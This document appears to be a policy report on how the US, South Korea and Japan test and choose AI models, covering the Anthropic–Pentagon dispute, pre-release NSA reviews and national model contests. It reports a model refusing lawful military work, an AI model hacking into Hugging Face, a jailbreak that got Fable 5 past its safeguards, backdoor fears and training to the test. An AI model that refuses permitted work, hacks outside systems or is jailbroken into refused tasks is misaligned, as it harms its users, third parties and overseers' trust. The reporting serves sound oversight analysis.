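| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
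|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Effect of skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
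| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling depends on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to include training a product not to do certain things. By that reading, nearly every frontier developer manipulates its models by training them to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that the refusals threaten national security. In Anthropic's case, the majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as reported in Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

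Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the other agencies may not carry out Trump's order to stop using it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

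### How much testing was behind the designation?

Judging by the record the government gave the federal court in the Northern District of California, the whole technical case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth had announced the designation the previous Friday. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael runs research and engineering, and he was still negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, but he was still both the evaluator and a party to the dispute.

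Michael wrote that Claude could contain backdoors and that its behaviour could drift over time. The record has nothing on how a backdoor would work, on the tests that the department and its contractors already run on each new version, or on why those tests would miss a sabotaged one. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after installation. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

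The Pentagon's more practical worry, that Claude would refuse lawful military work, is easy to test. Evaluators could have given Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and its competitors the same few hundred lawful tasks and counted the refusals. The closest evidence in the case is the CDC's experience, which involved a different version of the model. The refusal rate would have shown how often the problem arises, though even a low rate wouldn't have settled who should control the model's use.

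Civilian agencies acted without waiting for any evaluation. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi on the day of Trump's post. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, saying its use was now prohibited.

Other officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that a contract was "very close". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it and that OMB was preparing rules for agencies' use. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that a tool for finding software flaws is useful even if its maker is difficult, and that an unexpected refusal does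 little harm in that work. But that reasoning would have required officials to consider each use separately, and the designation covered everything the company sold.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June, Trump issued general rules for national security agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. He complained that earlier administrations had fostered dependence on single suppliers.

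The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military relies on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. Trump named no company, but his advisers probably had the dispute with Anthropic in mind.

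An agency head can waive this for up to a year if a company's services are necessary for national security, for example for testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days of granting it.

The memorandum requires no similar report when an agency drops a company, and it doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or who should assess them. An official therefore has to explain more when keeping a disfavoured supplier than when removing one that evaluators like. A company whose contract is terminated still has some rights under ordinary contract law, but the memorandum creates none that it could enforce in court.

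Trump's memorandum requires agencies to test the AI systems they adopt, and it gave the NSA and others 120 days to submit standard methods for review. Outsiders may see little of this, because officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate" and some of the policy is in a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

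### Speed, choice and missing comparisons

The case for these shortcuts is strong. The models on offer can change several times before a competition ends. With several suppliers already signed up, an agency can switch when one raises its price, falls behind or clashes with the president. Agencies that lost Claude in February could turn to other companies' models immediately. Officials can also learn more by using two chatbots for a month than by reading two proposals.

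But officials can have several models available without knowing which is best for a particular job. In the invented competition for the housing agency, the evaluation board counted each chatbot's bad summaries. An official who orders from OneGov has no such counts, and no ordering rule requires anyone to produce them. Price doesn't help either when everything costs about a dollar, so staff will probably use whatever they already know from home.

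The government also has less to explain when it doesn't hold a competition. A losing bidder can make an agency defend its reasoning, which is how the Army's AI reports became public in the TRAX case. The public learned about the Grok warnings from leaks, and about Michael's four pages because Anthropic could afford to sue. A smaller company might have accepted its exclusion without suing.

For low-risk work, such as drafting appointment letters, speed matters more than a formal comparison. Skipping the comparison is harder to defend for classified systems or decisions to refuse benefits, particularly when an evaluator has already objected. Even without a full source selection, the official who signs a OneGov order or an other transaction agreement could attach a one-page record of who tested the model, what they found, who disagreed and why the purchase went ahead anyway.

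The housing agency can also compare the chatbots itself after ordering, so it knows what the better one is worth when the 42-cent price ends in March 2027.

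## Who decides when a model is reviewed before release?

GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates apply once a company has a model to sell. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers the weeks before that. Under the order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a company can let the government examine a new model before outsiders get it.

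The administration was mainly worried about hacking. Anthropic had given Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, to about 50 organisations, and on the day Trump signed the order the company announced that about 200 would get it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate between officials who feared that such models would speed up cyberattacks and officials who didn't want to regulate AI. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order gives it up to 30 days.

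### A secret benchmark and 30 days of access

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify a score or list any tasks.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, though another section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better security tools. The 30 days end when the partners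 get the model, and the order does not limit how long everyone else then waits.

The Director of the NSA makes the central decision after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Read literally, the sentence that gives the Director this power covers only where the threshold lies, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also covering whether a particular model has reached the threshold. NIST helps design the scheme but isn't on the list of those to consult about the threshold, so the testers at CAISI, which is part of NIST, may have no say in it.

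Testers can disagree about whether a model is covered even when the benchmark is secret. In a hypothetical example, the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and any model that solves at least 60 is covered. A new model solves 55 in an ordinary run. One tester spends three more days giving it better tools and hints, and it solves 64. She wants the model covered because a determined attacker would do the same. Her colleagues think the higher score partly reflects her own skill.

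Under the Army's rule on minority opinions, the decision-maker would receive the tester's view and her reasons. Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent rule. The officials whom the Director consults don't vote, and nobody has to record their disagreement. The Director doesn't have to give the developer or the public an explanation, and the order gives the developer no appeal and no rights enforceable in court. Agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score. The NSA may well keep classified notes of internal objections, but outsiders couldn't tell.

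The scheme is voluntary, and Trump's order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that he couldn't have imposed such a system without authority from Congress. A developer could therefore, in principle, decline to take part and release its model when it liked.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

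The agencies still had seven weeks to finish the framework when the Commerce Department intervened separately on Friday 12 June. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from the publicly available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy research group, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

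Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that Amazon alerted administration officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations of the model. The order didn't follow from any systematic test showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals.

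Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and that cyber defenders do it routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. But an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

A jailbreak can be serious even if it is first used for ordinary tasks, because it might also unlock something worse. Testers could have checked this by trying similar jailbreaks on Fable 5 and its closest competitors and comparing what each model would then do. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and asks whether a phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to the same order, but the government has published nothing that answers his question.

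The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 19 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the letter ending the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Sexton notes that officials didn't explain what had changed to make the models safe. Without that explanation, the next company to receive a 90-minute order won't know what it has to offer to get the order lifted.

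At the time, CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. BIS, another part of the Commerce Department, shut the models down. It isn't public whether CAISI's testers thought the jailbreak justified the shutdown. If one of them had agreed with Anthropic, no procedure would have brought that view to Lutnick.

The Atlantic Council also thinks BIS used the wrong tool. Export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, but BIS suspended a whole service for every foreign user without tying the order to a prohibited use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a harsh critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, still grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

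### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

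As far as the public record shows, OpenAI received a request, not a legal order. But it had just seen a competitor lose its main products because, according to the White House, the competitor had refused to cooperate quickly enough. The Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached almost the same conclusion.

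The GPT-5.6 release also went beyond the published order, which covers access for up to 30 days before partners get a model. The order has no stage at which officials clear a model for the general public, but they seem to have done so for GPT-5.6. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She put the number of organisations approved for early access at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria for joining them.

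The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the administration said it had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so it was unclear which models it covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

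Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meeting or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A source told Nolan that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition.

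The government reportedly asks for models as close to launch-ready as possible. A model can change a good deal in its last weeks of training, so testing it late means officials see more or less what the public will get. But by then the company has a finished product and a launch date, so testers who find a serious problem would have to ask for an expensive delay.

During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Axios reported that employees' access would be limited, which Nolan takes to mean that the company's own staff may have to stop using the model, at least partly, during the review. Unreleased models can already cause trouble when used inside a company. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

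Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Officials can't recall these models after release, so reviewing them beforehand would be especially useful, although DeepSeek and Alibaba were never likely to submit theirs to the NSA. American companies that release open weights worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

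### Who runs the reviews?

The published order gives the NSA the central role, and the agency wants a broad one. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key part in the testing programme, though the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies had joined. Nolan's sources describe a looser process in which various administration officials, not one agency, run each review. These accounts are compatible if the NSA does the technical testing and a wider group discusses what to do about the results, but no official has confirmed that division of work.

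CAISI's position is weaker than its expertise would suggest. It has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton, and no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Outsiders would then lose the kind of report that let them check the claim that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

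The Commerce Secretary has the power that companies fear most, because BIS can enforce an export order. So the people who test a model, the people who negotiate with its developer and the person who can shut it down may work for three different organisations. A source selection also separates these roles, but it requires a written report at each handover. No such requirement has been made public for model reviews. If the NSA's testers had found GPT-5.6 harmless on 28 June, only insiders would know why the public had to wait until 9 July.

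In September the White House added a different kind of check. Six companies signed a one-page accord agreeing to safety policies, internal monitoring and outside audits, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. These auditors may see more than the NSA does in 30 days, but the companies choose and pay them.

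### One office sets the threshold and judges against it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that nobody outside could catch a mistake. In the invented example, the Director could raise the threshold from 60 tasks to 70 after seeing a model score 64, and the model would escape review. The Director could also lower it to 50 to require review of a model from a company the president dislikes. Either change might have a good technical reason, but no outsider could check it.

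Drug regulators also combine the two roles, setting standards and ruling on individual drugs. But De Mooy notes that in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls, companies normally get an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it.

The federation proposes putting federally funded research and development centres between the developers and the NSA as additional assessors. These are non-profit institutions that do long-term technical work for government agencies. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government officials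 would still make the final decision, much as agencies do with cloud services under FedRAMP. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

This would address the companies' influence better than it would address the government's influence. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already sponsors their work, so a centre that told the NSA its threshold was badly placed would be criticising its own customer. Even so, a second team with access to the benchmark could notice that a threshold had moved and record it in a written report. The proposal would do more if the NSA Director had to respond to any report he or she rejected.

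Defenders of the present arrangement usually cite the need for secrecy. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them or tune it to score just below the threshold, and a detailed list of what makes a model dangerous would help attackers. That is a strong reason to keep the test questions classified, and De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret. But she points out that export rules for encryption have long included a public threshold in bits, so that companies know their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. Officials could similarly publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, how many models they had reviewed, and how long the reviews took, without revealing any tasks.

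Several bills and laws set a published threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which a developer can measure in advance. The usual figure in the United States is 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. But better methods get more ability out of the same computing, and a little extra training can make a model much better at one thing, such as hacking. De Mooy would therefore use computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

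The federation concedes that another assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. With at most 30 days, a second round of testing would have to overlap with the NSA's, and the NSA would have to hand over its benchmark at the start. An invited expert who needs two weeks to get access is of little use. In a lighter version, the centre would check the benchmark and threshold once or twice a year and leave individual models to the NSA, but then nobody outside the NSA would have seen the 55 and the 64.

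The last defence of the scheme is that it is voluntary, so an error by the NSA does a developer little harm. That is mostly true of the order as Trump wrote it, since designation leads only to a request for access, which a company can refuse. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the voluntary design as a weakness because a major developer might decline and leave a gap. The defence is much less convincing after June. A company that refuses access now has to consider whether it will hear from BIS, and one that agrees still can't find out what standard officials will use to judge it.

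The Atlantic Council wants Congress to separate the roles by law. CAISI would evaluate models, CISA would supply threat data, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Before suspending a widely used product, officials would have to document broad, ongoing harm in writing and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The council acknowledges that companies may share less with CAISI if what they disclose can be used to shut them down.

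De Mooy would go further on deadlines and have the model released by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a legal power and gives its reasons. That would put pressure on officials to finish, but a dangerous model could also be released because a testing team was short of staff.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Three bills would each replace the improvised system with a statutory one under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would keep the NSA in charge and make its review mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

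| | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other officials | Nobody, under the order itself | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | Commerce Secretary | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Commerce regulator | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Models must meet federal safety standards |
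| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to a simple licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary would have an emergency power to block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises companies "due process" but does not say what reasons a blocked developer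 would receive.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, shows what De Mooy's deadline might look like in law. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release it if the government didn't finish in time. If the government did finish, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. This would give the NSA Director more power than Trump's order does.

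Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has more detailed rules on evaluators than the summary.

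In that version, independent verification organisations assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether benefits such as faster drug research outweigh that risk.

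Sexton explains that verifiers who find an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. But no one has to approve each model before its release. He also warns that verifiers paid by the companies they audit could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

The July text gives verifiers an unusual and strong commercial incentive to record their doubts, even if a client would prefer a clean report. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The same rule may lead verifiers to list every conceivable risk to protect themselves, which would make the reports harder to use.

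This protection belongs to the organisation, though. If two of its five testers think a model is unsafe and the other three disagree, the rule doesn't help the two, and the report may contain only the majority's view. The public probably wouldn't see the report either. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), a summary of the July bill, notes that assessment reports sent to the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

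Every two years, the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds that determine which models and developers the bill covers, and publish its conclusion and reasons. The bill lets the department raise the computing threshold above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although better training methods allow smaller runs to produce more dangerous models over time.

The July bill also provides for panels of experts to advise Commerce on granting and revoking verifiers' licences. The clause creating them has no rule on votes or minority views, so Commerce would decide whether an outvoted expert could attach reasons to the panel's advice. Hashim and colleagues describe no right for evaluators to record disagreement in any of the three bills they compare. All three bills also depend on people who are hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier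 AI* (2026), a review of another proposed federal framework, warns that neither the evaluation methods nor a pool of certified assessors exists yet and that building them will take years.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for comments on their text in November. The Act's evaluators would work for the government, so a rule like the Army's on minority opinions could apply to them directly, and adding it would take only a sentence or two.

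## How do governments outside the United States choose?

South Korea selects AI models through a public elimination contest. In June 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project (Dokpamo for short), in which Korean companies compete to build large general-purpose models. The target is about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The government is supporting model development rather than buying a chatbot for its officials. It gives the surviving teams data and the use of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, so each round determines which teams have the resources to continue.

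### The first round and the meaning of "independent"

Five teams entered: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry worked out the method with them in advance, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts for 35 and users for 25.

The ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. LG's team came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI was eliminated because it missed a benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud's elimination was a surprise because, as The Asia Business Daily noted, only NC AI would have been eliminated on points alone.

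The ministry had ruled that Naver Cloud's model wasn't independent. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* explains that the model reused some weights from outside the company. The weights belonged to an encoder, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into numbers the rest of the model can use.

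A strict reading of "independent" suits a project that is supposed to reduce reliance on foreign technology. If a foreign developer trained part of the model, Korean engineers may not know what went into that part, and the developer may offer the next version on worse terms. But developers reuse published components all the time, and nobody can take back an encoder that a company has already downloaded. Independence is also hard to define, because a team that trains every weight itself may still have copied the model's design from a published paper.

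The ministry doesn't seem to have settled how to define independence before the contest, because it was still considering clearer criteria after the result, possibly with points for degrees of independence. More testing wouldn't have helped Naver Cloud, since the dispute was about that definition.

Eliminated teams had ten days to object. The ministry also reopened one place and let Naver Cloud and NC AI apply for it alongside newcomers. ZDNet Korea's *정부, '독파모' 탈락팀 이의제기 접수…"새 정예팀 선발에 특혜 없어* (2026) reports that the ministry denied designing the extra place to rescue a particular company. The place went to a startup, Motif Technologies.

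### How the highest-scoring model came last

In the second round, the ministry split the benchmark points in two. Up to 25 came from the Intelligence Index, a single score that the private testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks. The other 15 came from tests by NIA, a Korean public agency, in seven areas including Korean language and reliability. Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points. Among the users, 49 heads of AI startups gave up to 15 points and 185 members of the public gave up to 10.

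According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), a transcript of the results briefing, about 1,400 people applied to join the ministry's public panel. Officials drew 200 at random, checked them for conflicts of interest and filtered out block votes for or against one company. They also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model to the test, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

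Motif had the best benchmark score of the four teams but finished last. The scores that the ministry eventually released are in the daily Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라*. For the three surviving teams, the user scores below are the total minus the other scores.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
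| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif first complained about how the ministry converted benchmark scores into points. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) shows that the ministry treated the index as a mark out of 100 and scaled it to 25, so Motif's 47 became 11.75 points and its 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four. The best model in the world scored about 63, so it would have earned only about 16 of the 25 points.

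Other conversions would have been just as defensible. If the best entrant had received the full 25 points and the others a proportional share, SK Telecom would have had 80.4 points in total, Upstage 80.2, Motif 78.9 and LG 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated instead. If the ministry had given full marks to the world's best model, Motif would still have come last, one point behind LG. The ministry did fix its rule beforehand, and it says the teams agreed to the criteria without objection. Still, a seemingly minor choice of conversion decided which company lost support worth about 40 billion won over the next six months.

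Motif's second complaint was about the experts, who ranked the four teams in exactly the opposite order to the Artificial Analysis index, with LG first and Motif last. The two rankings could reasonably differ because the experts were judging other things. The OhmyNews article *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that LG did well with them for its plans for working with partners abroad and its management of AI risks. Upstage got credit for trials in real services such as the web portal Daum. Yet Motif had developed more of its own technology, including the model's design and training software, than one might expect of a loser in a contest about independence.

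The ministry published one expert mark per team. Motif's was 2.4 points below LG's, which could mean that all ten experts thought it slightly worse, or that eight saw no difference and two marked it 12 points lower. The ministry didn't publish the individual marks and reasons needed to distinguish these cases.

### How the scores came out

The ministry had at first published even less. On 18 August 2026 it gave the average for each category and the gap between first and fourth place. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that more detail could invite misreadings and harm a company unfairly. Kim (2026) objected that the announcement made clear only which teams remained. Two days later the ministry released part of the results but held back the totals and rankings, according to Money Today (2026). It published the rest on 27 August, after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed.

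Motif also asked for the experts' detailed criteria and whether the users knew whose model they were rating, since a famous brand might have helped its rivals. It said it wouldn't take part in the third round whatever the outcome (세계일보, *글로벌 벤치마크 1위하고 탈락한 모티프, 독파모 평가 이의제기*). The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) covers the company's objection and the ministry's defence of its scoring weights. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the three finalists in November.

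The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was less sure of the method than his officials. He asked whether an evaluation designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months (곽, 2026, *모티프 “성능 지표 1등인데 독파모 탈락”… 평가기준 공개 요청·이의 신청*). LG's progress supports his concern. About eight weeks after releasing the model that came last on benchmarks, LG had a new version that scored more than 70% higher across 24 tests, by LG's own measurements (이, 2026, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*).

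Outside specialists quoted in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, have suggested changes for the third round. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that if a foreign index counts for too much, the national budget will end up serving a foreign leaderboard. He wants usability measured with reproducible numbers, such as response time and running cost, rather than by an "impression vote". Park Seung-hee, an executive at a software company, wants evaluators to record which model version and surrounding system they tested.

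These proposals conflict slightly. Response times are easy to reproduce, but they don't measure whether a summary left out a surgeon's letter. A person has to check for that, and people disagree, so the results are harder to reproduce.

Ryu credits the contest with lifting a Korean model to third place by country in the Artificial Analysis rankings, and the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world narrowed from 19 points to 16 between the two rounds. But the ministry then dropped the team with the best Korean model. Many people in the industry call the attempt to pick models through knockout rounds a failure.

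The ministry still plans to choose the last two teams in mid-February 2027, but the government is moving most of its money to a separate frontier AI programme. Next year's budget proposal sets aside 4.7 trillion won for it, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (조, 2026, *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*). The two winners will get the first invitation to join the programme, so the February marks matter much more for access to it than for the contest's own prize.

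### Japan's unseen exam

Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), which runs the government's shared IT, built a platform called Gennai where officials can chat with a model or use ready-made tools for jobs like translation. In November 2025 the agency gave them a choice of three American models, Amazon's Nova Lite and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, according to its slides (デジタル庁, 2026). In December it invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer their own models.

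*ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's Digital Agency, lists the conditions for companies applying to supply Japanese-made language models for Gennai, the government's AI system. The model had to run on the government's own cloud service, securely enough for officials to enter sensitive but unclassified information. The company had to show benchmark results against leading foreign models, preferably from an independent tester, and explain how it kept pirated material out of its training data. It also had to provide the model free until March 2027 and let the agency publish part of the evaluation.

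The agency then tested each company's model in an online session. It showed the company 50 questions for the first time, watched the model answer and collected the results. Each company got different questions, drawn at random, and had to keep them secret. The published samples include requests to summarise the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which doesn't exist, to explain which nationality is the laziest, and to find the flaw in the argument that a country should restrict ice cream because sales rise along with drownings.

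Some questions test whether a model can accurately explain Japan's history and the government's official positions. A US agency working under the "ideological neutrality" principle might hesitate to include such questions. They are reasonable for a tool that drafts official letters, but graders have to distinguish knowing a government's position from endorsing it.

Showing companies the questions only on the day of the exam guards against leaked test data better than any public benchmark can. Drawing different questions for each company adds protection but makes the results harder to compare, since one company may get an easier set. With only fifty questions, a model that handles 84% of such questions well will still match or beat one that handles 90% well in roughly one exam out of five. This matters less for a pass mark than for a ranking, and the agency did not rank the companies.

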